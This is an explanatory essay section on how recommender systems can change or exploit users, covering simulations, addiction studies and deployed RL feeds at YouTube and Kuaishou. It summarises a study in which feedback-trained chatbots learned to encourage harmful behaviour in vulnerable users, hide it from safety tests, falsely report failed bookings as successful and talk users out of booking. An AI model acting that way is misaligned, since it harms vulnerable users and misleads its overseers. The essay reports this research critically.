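To see how this could affect a feed, Krueger and colleagues simulated a service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user selects that article or another. A small neural network learns to predict the selection, and its success is measured by accuracy, not clicks.

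Users change according to two hand-written rules. First, a user type's interest in a topic rises whenever an article on that topic gets the top position. This imitates the "illusory truth effect", in which people find a claim more believable after repeated exposure. Second, a user type's loyalty to the service changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, so readers who like what they see come back more often and others less often.

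If the audience becomes more uniform, the recommender can become more accurate without getting better at prediction. After a few hundred rounds, a single user type typically made up almost all of the audience. The rules guarantee some change in the audience whatever the training method, so the question was whether population-based training would add to it.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with this outer loop and 20 without, using the same random starting conditions. Each trial had 20 recommenders, and the outer loop selected among them for accuracy every ten rounds. With the outer loop, recommenders reached high accuracy sooner. Their users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster.

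More accurate recommenders might change users more for some other reason, so the fair comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop produced larger shifts than those with plain training only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent. Below that level, they produced smaller shifts. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive. The overall pattern also required user types to start out about equally common and loyalty to change faster than interests.

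Context swapping did not work here, as it made no significant difference to the shifts under population-based training and mainly slowed learning without the outer loop. Every copy of the environment required the same behaviour in the unit tests, but the audiences in the news service soon diverged, so a recommender that moved to another copy met readers it had not learned to predict. A company that rotated its models between countries would probably have the same problem.

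Selecting models by their later results is ordinary engineering practice, and companies have begun to automate it. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from YouTube in which language-model agents propose changes to the ranking model, including new definitions of its reward. Another agent ranks the candidates, tests the most promising in live experiments and collects business metrics that take days or weeks to register. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other systems of this kind.

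At YouTube, the ranking model's reward comes from behaviour within a session, while the outer loop uses results over a longer period. This resembles the arrangement in which the myopic learners failed, except that YouTube's ranking model already uses reinforcement learning, the agents select designs instead of copying trained models, and engineers review the metrics at the end. Wang and colleagues report small gains, such as 0.05 per cent on a YouTube-wide metric from a new reward, and nothing in their account indicates that the system steers viewers. However, a design that raised the metric by changing viewers would look the same in those results as one that served them better.

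### Drift without an incentive

Even a policy with no incentive to change its users may change them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in each item as a number that changes every time the system shows the item. The process is called *degenerate* if the user's interests can end up arbitrarily far from where they started. It is weakly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink again, and strongly degenerate if the distance grows without limit.

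Their simplest version of the model is

next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b

where k and b are constants for a given user and item. If b = 0, k = 0.05 and interest starts at 1, it reaches about 11.5 after 50 showings. If k = −0.05, it shrinks to about 0.08. So with a positive k, repeated exposure makes a mild interest extreme, and with a slightly negative one, interest settles down however often the item appears. Jiang and colleagues also prove results for random changes. Interest degenerates at least weakly if there is a level above which it always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling.

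They then simulated one user and 100 items, of which the system shows five at each of 5,000 steps. A click moves her interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They compared five recommenders, over 30 runs:

| Recommender | How it picks the five items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | knows how fast each interest moves and picks the fastest | fastest by far |
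| Oracle | knows her present interests and picks the highest | second |
| Thompson sampling | learns from clicks and tries items according to its uncertainty | third |
| Upper confidence bound | learns from clicks and tries every unseen item first | fourth |
| Random | picks without regard to her interests | slowest |

The Oracle, a perfect myopic recommender, still moved the user's interests much faster than random selection did, because she clicks on what she likes and the clicks strengthen the liking. The Optimal Oracle maximises clicks over the long run, and its lead over the Oracle indicates how much drift a strategy of changing the user adds. Making a recommender myopic may remove that extra drift, but not the drift that personalisation causes on its own.

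In this model, making the Oracle slightly less accurate by adding a little random noise to its choices unexpectedly sped up the drift, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew faster than that of the user's initial favourites. More noise slowed the drift again. Even random selection causes drift in the long run, because the set of items is fixed and each one is shown repeatedly.

The best remedies that Jiang and colleagues found were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no single item appears too often. When the supply of items grew steadily, drift stopped under random selection and both algorithms that learned from clicks. It continued under the two oracles, so new content helps only if the recommender shows it.

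A newer simulation, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models users in much more detail. It uses a language model to simulate 4,905 Amazon buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games, based on their purchase histories. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender offers every simulated customer five products, the language model chooses one, and the researchers retrain the recommender on the choices. Every five cycles, the language model also updates each customer's profile to reflect her choices.

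The recommenders learned to predict the next purchase. Yang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning to compare model designs fairly, so nothing in training rewarded a recommender for changing its customers. The range of product categories offered to each customer still ended up narrower than it began in nearly every comparison. The one exception was OneRec, a large language-model recommender, which offered a wider range of fine-grained toy categories throughout.

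The models also differed in how much customers' recommendations overlapped. For office products, the average overlap between two customers' final lists (shared products as a fraction of all products on either list) was 0.22 with SASRec, a conventional recommender, and 0.06 with OneRec. A model's design can therefore affect the outcome even when the training goal is much the same.

These figures describe what the recommenders offered, not what customers wanted. A narrow list may leave customers' tastes unchanged, and tastes can shift without a narrow list. The set-up also forces each customer to take one of the five products in every cycle. A bored customer cannot refuse them all, so the recommender gets no feedback showing that it offered the wrong things.

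### How much depends on the assumed users

Neither experiment measures how real people change, and a sceptic can object that the results follow from what the designers assumed. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule by which opposing posts polarise partisans, and the learning algorithm found it. Krueger and colleagues state explicitly that they designed their simulated audience to shift.

Other assumptions lead to other results. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a modelled user who clicks on everything drifts away from her initial opinion, but one who gradually cuts down her use returns to it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends and finds conditions under which cutting down in this way leaves a person better off, even though she sees less content. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User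 Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains recommenders on simulated users who get bored with repetitive content and end the session early, so a recommender can get more clicks from them by offering variety.

Users may also influence one another, which the polarisation experiment leaves out. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites an earlier model in which the recommender maximised engagement and the presence of already radicalised users helped radicalise everyone else. In the 2025 paper's own model, a user's opinion affects how long she watches something, and how long she watches affects how far her opinion moves.

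The objection is therefore right about the size of the effect, and often about its direction. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the direction from published studies, but they chose the strength of the effect, its permanence and the ceiling themselves. Their result therefore can't be used to estimate how many real users a recommender would polarise.

The objection has less force against claims that do not depend on those numbers. A single counterexample, even from a toy world, is enough to refute the claim that a recommender cannot learn to steer people unless its designers intend it to, or the claim that making each learner myopic always prevents steering. Comparisons also hold up better than absolute figures. Krueger and colleagues changed only the training method and kept the reward and the rules for users fixed, so the method explains the difference in their results. Such a difference can still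 depend on the conditions, and theirs reversed below about 60 per cent accuracy.

Tests of remedies also tell us more when the remedy fails than when it succeeds. Context swapping's failure in a simple simulation is a good reason to doubt that it would work in a real service, but its success in the unit tests did not reliably predict how it would do even in the next simulation. The same caution applies to the penalty on preference shifts that Micah Carroll and co-authors tested on simulated users.

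Simulations can also show that deliberate manipulation is feasible, where manipulating users is the goal rather than a by-product of seeking clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) builds on the polarisation experiment but gives the agents rewards designed to encourage manipulation. It presents this as a warning about future uses, not as proof that anyone is doing it now.

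Experiments on real platforms involve real users rather than simulated ones, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that they are limited by platform restrictions and short observation periods. A short experiment could easily miss a strategy that loses clicks at first and increases engagement only after months. Simulations can cover the longer period, but they rely on assumptions about how people change during it.

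When language models simulate the users, nobody has to write the rule by which users change, but that rule becomes harder to inspect. Anyone can read and dispute the polarisation rule in the Q-learning experiment, whereas *SimUSER* (2025), which uses language models to test recommenders, acknowledges that the reasons for its simulated users' behaviour are unexplored. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) cites studies suggesting that language models reproduce some patterns in people's survey answers. However, matching people's answers at one moment is a much easier test than changing as people do over months of exposure to a feed.

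Researchers have also begun to use such models to train recommenders. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) rewards a policy for the engagement that a language model predicts. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the predicted engagement changed accordingly. A simulated user who responds to her history in this way is more realistic than one with fixed tastes, but the policy can also steer her. It might learn to exploit quirks found only in the simulator, or tendencies that real people have.

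## Exploiting weaknesses users already have

A feed can also raise engagement without changing what users want. Suppose Dana means to spend ten minutes on the app before bed but usually stays for an hour, because each video makes her curious about the next. A policy that picks such videos exploits her difficulty in stopping. It could also exploit other weaknesses, such as a bias in how people learn from rewards or a gambling problem.

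Kasirzadeh and Evans's proposed test for user tampering would miss this behaviour, because it detects only policies shaped by their influence on later preferences, and Dana's preferences stay the same. A short horizon also gives little protection, because exploiting a weakness can increase engagement immediately. The steering plan in the worked example lost clicks at first, whereas a video that Dana can't resist adds watch time the same night.

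### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest to explain how a platform can misread its users. The guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills it, although she was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper assumes that the platform wants to make users happy but can observe only what they do, so the harm in the model doesn't depend on greed.

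Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. They call p the *moreishness* of the content.

The reflective self gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Each item takes time the user could have spent elsewhere, and that time is worth W. Once the reflective self has had enough, it gains nothing from further items, but the user still loses W on each one for as long as the impulsive self keeps going.

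A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. The second lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding them up gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. For an illustration, let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let the platform vary only the moreishness of its content:

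| Moreishness (p) | Items the reflective self wants | Items after it has had enough | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as she stays away | none | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow by half while the user's welfare falls from 5 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest expected sessions leaves the user with zero welfare. If moreishness rises further, she quits "cold turkey", even though the platform's figures had only improved until then.

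Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose that the more compelling items are also better, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Welfare now rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where an average session lasts 18.6 items. Session length keeps increasing as p rises, so the platform can't use it to detect when welfare has passed its peak. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed by engagement would have the same problem.

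The model counts only the reflective self's welfare. This is a judgement that its wishes should prevail over the impulsive self's. The model also assumes that the reflective self can forecast how much it will gain from a visit, so welfare never falls below zero in the table. A user who underestimated her own impulsiveness could keep coming back even though the visits left her worse off.

### How much use comes from lapses of self-control

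*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates how much less people would use social media if they could stick to their plans. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation, which the two-selves model leaves out, means that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow. Self-control problems mean that people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

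In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It tested two randomly assigned treatments.

The first treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, for three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of habit formation.

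The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Participants would also give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they had no trouble stopping.

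Those 22 minutes understate the total effect if self-control problems also build habits. Allcott and colleagues therefore fitted an economic model to the experimental results and estimated that, without self-control problems, long-run use would be 48 minutes a day lower, a reduction of 31 per cent. This estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade, although most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

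Individuals differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. It estimates the average loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across American users. But people can overuse a product they still value, and the brief cites estimates of a single platform's total benefit that range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

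Cutting back raised the paid group's score on an index of well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants also forecast their own behaviour fairly well. The control group underestimated its use in the next period by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. That is close to the foresight that Kleinberg and colleagues assume, although people can predict how long they will scroll more easily than whether it will be worthwhile.

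Allcott and colleagues acknowledge caveats to the estimate. The participants volunteered, their average age was 34, and the experiment began early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, so a settings menu alone would probably have had less effect.

The experiment varied payments and time limits but not the feeds, which is its main limitation as evidence of what recommender policies learn. Some of the 48 minutes were spent in web browsers, and people might also overuse a purely chronological feed. The experiment does show that many people have the weakness and that it accounts for a lot of use, which a reward based on time spent counts like any other use.

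### Learning to exploit human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used three laboratory games to test whether a learning system could discover how to use such a weakness without a psychologist pointing it out. For each game, they first recorded people playing an ordinary version and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against this network, which simulated a human player. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new people recruited online.

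| Game | What the adversary controlled | Its goal | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, over and over | when each square would pay out, with exactly 25 payouts assigned to each | make people choose a target square | 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Press a key at common signals and hold back at rare ones | the order of the signals, but not how many of each | cause mistakes | 139 people averaged 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, against 9.5 with a random order |
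| Invest money with a partner who may pay some back, for 10 rounds | how much the partner paid back | in one version, earn as much as possible; in the other, equalise the two players' earnings | the first version earned more than random repayment did, and the second left a smaller gap between the players |

In the first game, the adversary had to assign equal numbers of payouts to both squares, so it assigned the non-target square's payouts to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square. For example, some simulated players tended to try the non-target square once and then switch back. The adversary placed a payout there on the next round, when they had just switched.

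In the investment game, the version that maximised its own earnings used tactics resembling a confidence trick. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round.

The adversary had learned something particular to people. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the Q-learning algorithm, the target got only 55 per cent of choices. An adversary trained on Q-learning reached 58 per cent against the simulated human. Each adversary exceeded 70 per cent against the kind of player it had trained on.

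Exploiting a weakness didn't always require personal data. In the key-pressing game, the adversary had no information about how each player was responding. It put more of the rare signals late in the session, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players didn't stay alert.

This is good evidence that a program can learn from ordinary records of behaviour to steer real people, and platforms have much larger records. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary explicitly for steering, the stakes were a few cents, and the adversary controlled nearly everything that mattered in the game. They also did not measure whether people's choices were bad for them. The same method produced a fairer result when the adversary's objective was to equalise earnings, so the objective made the difference.

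### A recommender that learns alongside a habitual user

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a recommender whose reward is closer to a platform's. It models the user and the recommender as players in a *Markov game*, which extends a Markov decision process to several decision-makers, each with a separate reward. One player's gain need not be the other's loss, so both can benefit from moderate use.

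The simulated user combines two ways of valuing an action:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The planned value comes from thinking ahead about consequences, and the habitual value comes from how rewarding the action has been before. With a low β, the user acts mainly on habit. She can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or seek the quick reward. A short session on social media may turn into a long one, and long sessions have unpleasant after-effects.

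The recommender gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. It keeps a running average of these points for each kind of content, weighted towards recent responses, and does no planning.

Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When most content was addictive for the users, an engagement-maximising recommender drove them mainly into a pattern the researchers label "addicted", meaning they chose quick rewards too often for their own long-term good. When most content was not addictive, users gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Balanced use was rare in either case.

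The researchers then added a second module that gains points when users avoid content and loses points when they stay too long. Addiction became less common, but many users eventually gave up the platform. Updating both modules after every interaction made balanced use more stable, and Livella and colleagues report that it reduced addictive patterns without sacrificing engagement.

The designers chose how addictive the content was for each population, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how common addiction is. It does show that compulsive use can arise even when the recommender doesn't plan ahead. The same training objective led users in one population to use the system compulsively and users in another to leave, so average time spent across both would not describe either population accurately.

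### Treating most users well and a few badly

A personalised policy can produce both outcomes within a single audience. Suppose 2 per cent of a service's users have a gambling problem. They click a betting post with probability 0.5, while everyone else clicks it with probability 0.02. All users click a cookery post with probability 0.2.

A policy that must show everyone the same post will show cookery, because the betting post would get only about 0.03 clicks per person. A policy that can tell the two groups apart gets more clicks by showing betting posts to the gamblers and cookery to the rest. It averages 0.206 clicks per person, 3 per cent more than showing cookery to everyone, but all of the harm falls on the gamblers, who are least able to resist the betting posts.

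Average satisfaction may not reveal the problem either. Suppose better personalisation raises the satisfaction of the other 98 per cent of users from 7.0 to 7.1 on a ten-point scale, while the gamblers' satisfaction drops from 7.0 to 3.0. The average still goes up, from 7.00 to 7.02. An operator would have to measure the gamblers' satisfaction separately, but it may not know who they are.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can lead a system to target users' existing weaknesses. They studied chatbots, which write their own replies, whereas a feed picks from existing posts. But they trained the chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as a recommender learns from its users' responses.

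In one setting, simulated users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some users are "gameable", meaning that they give good ratings to replies that encourage them to do it, while the others don't. Each user has a short background that hints at their character. In each round, the chatbot talks to the users, and the researchers train it towards the replies that earned especially good ratings and away from those that earned especially bad ones.

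The chatbot's developer had already trained it for safety, so it started out well behaved. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, as long as they included some detail that reliably went with those users' ratings.

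Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two exchanges. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but that training was unstable and didn't make the behaviour much worse. So the targeting didn't require long-term planning, though it did require information about the person giving the rating. Many chatbots learn from paid raters, and the model has no information about them that would let it single out individuals. A recommender, by contrast, usually has a long history of the person whose response it is optimised to increase.

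Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original, because the tests contained nothing that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Another remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It often helped, but it backfired in a setting where a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking fails. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

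Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before replying to a user. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

The experiment shows that a small minority of users can be enough to produce harmful behaviour if their ratings reward harm and the system can recognise them. No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many real users are at risk.

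### Body-image posts on Instagram

The closest evidence from a real feed concerns teenagers on Instagram. *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (Reuters, 2025) describes an internal document from Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta's researchers found that teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw more posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating and negative body image.

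The journalist 段's Chinese-language summary of the Reuters story gives the figures. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled the posts they saw over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, such posts made up 10.5 per cent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for teenagers who didn't report these feelings. The 223 also saw nearly twice as much material that Meta classes as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering, and it made up 27 per cent of their feed.

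The posts about bodies and eating didn't break Instagram's rules, but parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta they thought such posts could be harmful. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the research reflected the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making the service safer. He added that Meta was working to align what teenagers see with the standard for PG-13 films.

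Meta's researchers cautioned that they had found only a correlation, and that some of the teenagers might have been looking for this material. Someone who follows many fitness models, for example, would see a lot of such posts even in a chronological feed. The posts could also have made teenagers unhappy about their bodies. The survey grouped people by how they felt after using Instagram, so seeing the posts may have affected which group they were in.

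A third possibility is that the ranking model predicted these teenagers would linger on such posts and therefore showed them more. It could do this from patterns in past behaviour, without any concept of body image, just as a feed finds recipes for people who cook. The policy has learned to exploit a weakness only if a teenager can't look away but wishes she could, and in the log she looks the same as one who enjoys the posts.

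### Telling an exploit from a correlation

Vulnerable people may click on harmful posts under any recommendation policy. To show that a recommender has learned to exploit them, an investigator has to change its training, or at least its reward, while keeping the users and the available posts the same.

The chatbot experiment meets this standard within its simulation. Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, and compared its replies to two nearly identical users who differed only in character. After training, the model began to encourage harmful behaviour, and it directed this encouragement at the users who rewarded it. The laboratory games involved real people and nearly meet the standard. The adversary's behaviour followed from the goal the researchers set, but that goal was to steer people rather than to keep them engaged.

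Allcott and colleagues randomised people but didn't vary the recommendation policy. They can therefore attribute changes in screen time to their payments and limits, but they can't tell whether any feed had learned to prolong its users' sessions. The Instagram research randomised neither the teenagers nor the ranking, so it can't separate the three explanations.

Meta could narrow down the possible explanations by counting how many of the posts came from accounts the teenagers already followed and how many the system had recommended. A stronger test would measure body-image concerns first, then randomly give some teenagers a ranking with less weight on lingering and clicks. If the difference between vulnerable teenagers and the rest shrank under that ranking, the engagement reward would be causing at least part of the difference. To find out whether the posts harmed the teenagers, Meta would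 need to measure separately how they felt afterwards.

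## How deployed feeds are trained and what they do to users

Simulated recommenders learned to steer users when their training counted later rewards, or when an outer loop used later rewards to select among trained models. Real feeds meet these conditions to different degrees. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) observed that most practical recommenders were myopic, meaning they did not account for later rewards.

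A ranker of this kind is usually *supervised*, meaning that engineers train it to predict recorded responses, without regard to what happens afterwards. In X's published ranking code, for example, the value model is a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other actions. But Google and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have described live systems that take later outcomes into account.

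### YouTube's longer horizons

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the programs that pick candidate videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside a playing video. A separate model then ranks the candidates. The program is trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if high reward followed it. The reward reflects several kinds of user activity, and a video that nobody clicks gets no reward. Training credits each recommendation with the rewards of the next 4 to 10 hours.

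The logs are a problem for this method, because older versions of the policy and other recommenders on YouTube chose most of the videos in them. Chen and colleagues correct for this with an *importance weight*, the fraction in square brackets:

update = Σ [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here, a is the recommended video, s is a list of numbers that summarises the user's history, and R is the discounted reward in the hours that followed. The new policy would recommend the video with probability π(a | s), and the old recommenders did so with probability β(a | s). A logged recommendation counts double if the new policy would make it twice as often as the old ones did. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make it recommend the video more often to a user with that history.

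In a small simulation in the paper, ten items earn rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy picks the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner trained without the weight ends up picking the best item only 4.5 per cent of the time, as often as the worst. With the weight, it learns to pick the best item every time.

The weight in this formula covers only the current recommendation. An exact weight would also multiply in a ratio for every later recommendation, but such products vary enormously. Ten ratios of 2, for example, multiply to 1,024. Chen and colleagues left out the later ratios, so their learner in effect estimates what would happen if it changed one recommendation and the old recommenders chose the rest. A plan like the seven opposing posts in the worked example would therefore have to emerge over several rounds of training. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale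 Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios over several steps, which should make it easier to credit a whole sequence of recommendations.

Chen and colleagues also assumed that people rarely notice a video they don't click, so YouTube's system did not use ignored videos to update its picture of the user or its policy. The steering plan in the worked example relies on posts that irritate the user even though she mostly ignores them, and this system would give those posts hardly any credit. It could still learn that a video people do click leads to more viewing later, whatever the reason.

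Users see a page of videos at a time, so Chen and colleagues added a second correction. If the policy draws K videos independently, a video that has probability π on each draw appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. The correction therefore multiplies each video's update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, this factor is close to 16 when π is near zero, about 3.3 when π is 0.1, and nearly zero when π is 0.5. Training makes promising but rare videos more likely to appear on the page, and stops raising their probability once they are likely to appear there.

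In live tests, the page correction raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent and slightly reduced the number of videos viewed. The importance weight alone had no significant effect on viewing time, though people viewed 0.53 per cent more videos. Both arms of each test used the same reward, so these gains come from better use of the data. The tests did not measure what YouTube gained by counting several hours of activity instead of one response.

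Ie and colleagues did test the horizon, with a method called SlateQ. A *slate* is the set of items on a page, and the number of possible slates is far too large for a system to learn a value for each. Twenty videos already make 1,140 different slates of three. SlateQ breaks the value of a slate into values for single videos:

value of slate = Σ (probability that the user picks the video) × (long-term value if she picks it)

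Suppose a user picks one video with probability 0.3, leading to 20 minutes of viewing, and another with probability 0.2, leading to 40 minutes. The slate is then worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 14 minutes. The formula assumes that she picks at most one video and that the others have no effect on her, so SlateQ ignores unclicked videos, much like the REINFORCE system.

For three weeks, YouTube ranked the home page for a small share of its users by long-term value, which counted engagement over a period of days. The control group had the existing ranker, which estimated immediate engagement. Both rankers had the same network structure and inputs. Sessions in the long-term group had more engagement time throughout, and the difference was statistically significant.

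This is good evidence that a longer horizon increased engagement on YouTube, but it does not show how. In a simulation in the same paper, the long-horizon policies achieved more engagement because they recommended higher-quality documents, which kept sessions going. Better videos could also explain the live result, but so could videos that were harder to stop watching, or gradual changes in what viewers wanted. Ie and colleagues reported engagement, not what viewers thought of the videos, so their result does not distinguish between these explanations.

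### Training for retention at Kuaishou

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a policy that Kuaishou trains directly on whether people come back. After each session the system records the return time T, which runs from the last request of that session to the first request of the next. Training tries to minimise

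T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. There is no discounting within a session. The gap after the eleventh session still counts about 60 per cent as much as the gap after the first, so for someone who opens the app twice a day the horizon covers well over a week. The system also rewards watch time, likes and other immediate responses, partly because return times alone are too sparse and noisy to learn from.

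At each request, the policy picks eight weights for a value model, which then ranks the videos as usual. In Dana's case, it would set how much a predicted comment counts relative to a predicted like, and it could change that an hour later. Because it picks only the weights, it cannot plan a sequence of political posts for her, but it can learn that weighting long views more heavily, for example, brings people like her back sooner.

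Kuaishou compared this policy with an automated search for good weights, a method already in wide use. App openings rose by 0.45 per cent, daily users by 0.2 per cent and next-day retention by 0.053 per cent. The effects took about 100 days to build up. Cai and colleagues attribute the slow rise to continued training, which is plausible, but users slowly forming a habit would produce a similar curve.

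The researchers also tested different horizons in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. In a simplified version of the system, lengthening the horizon by raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 shortened the average return time from 2.00 to 1.96 days. The full system's other improvements reduced it further, to 1.89 days, so they helped more than the longer horizon did.

Of the systems described here, this system is closest to the theory because it is live, optimises over many sessions, and uses later behaviour as its reward. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects user satisfaction, but it can also reflect habit, which Allcott and colleagues found evidence of in their screen-time experiment.

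### Generative recommenders with a short horizon

Kuaishou has since moved part of its traffic to a single model, introduced in *OneRec* (2025), that replaces the usual sequence of retrieval and ranking. The OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the system turns every video into a code of three symbols and generates the code of the next video to show, much as a language model generates words. The model first learns to imitate past recommendations and then improves through reinforcement learning.

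The model generates 512 videos for each of a random 1 per cent of the users in its training data. A second network, trained on clicks, likes, viewing and other responses, scores each video for that user. Training then makes the model more likely to generate the videos that score above the average. This is reinforcement learning with a horizon of a single recommendation, because each reward concerns only one video.

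The next version replaced the scoring network with real responses. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that compares how long a user watched a video with how long she watched earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of results in each batch earn +1, a video she marks as disliked earns −1, and the rest earn nothing. The report argues that a policy can exploit errors in a scoring network, whereas real watch time reflects real preferences. Using watch time protects against that kind of faulty reward but not against user tampering, because if the feed has changed what Dana likes, the extra minutes she watches still count as real watch time.

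The choice of reward clearly affected what the policy did. In one comparison on Kuaishou's main app, the version trained on the scoring network raised comments by 15.5 per cent and time in the app by 0.27 per cent, while the version trained on watch time raised comments by only 0.9 per cent and time in the app by 0.30 per cent. OneRec-V2 also had effects that nobody had rewarded. When a test group got all its recommendations from it, views of new videos fell by 45 per cent on the main app and 37 per cent on Kuaishou Lite.

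| System | Reward | Horizon | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE | several user activities, zero without a click | 4–10 hours | 0.85% more viewing time, from the page correction |
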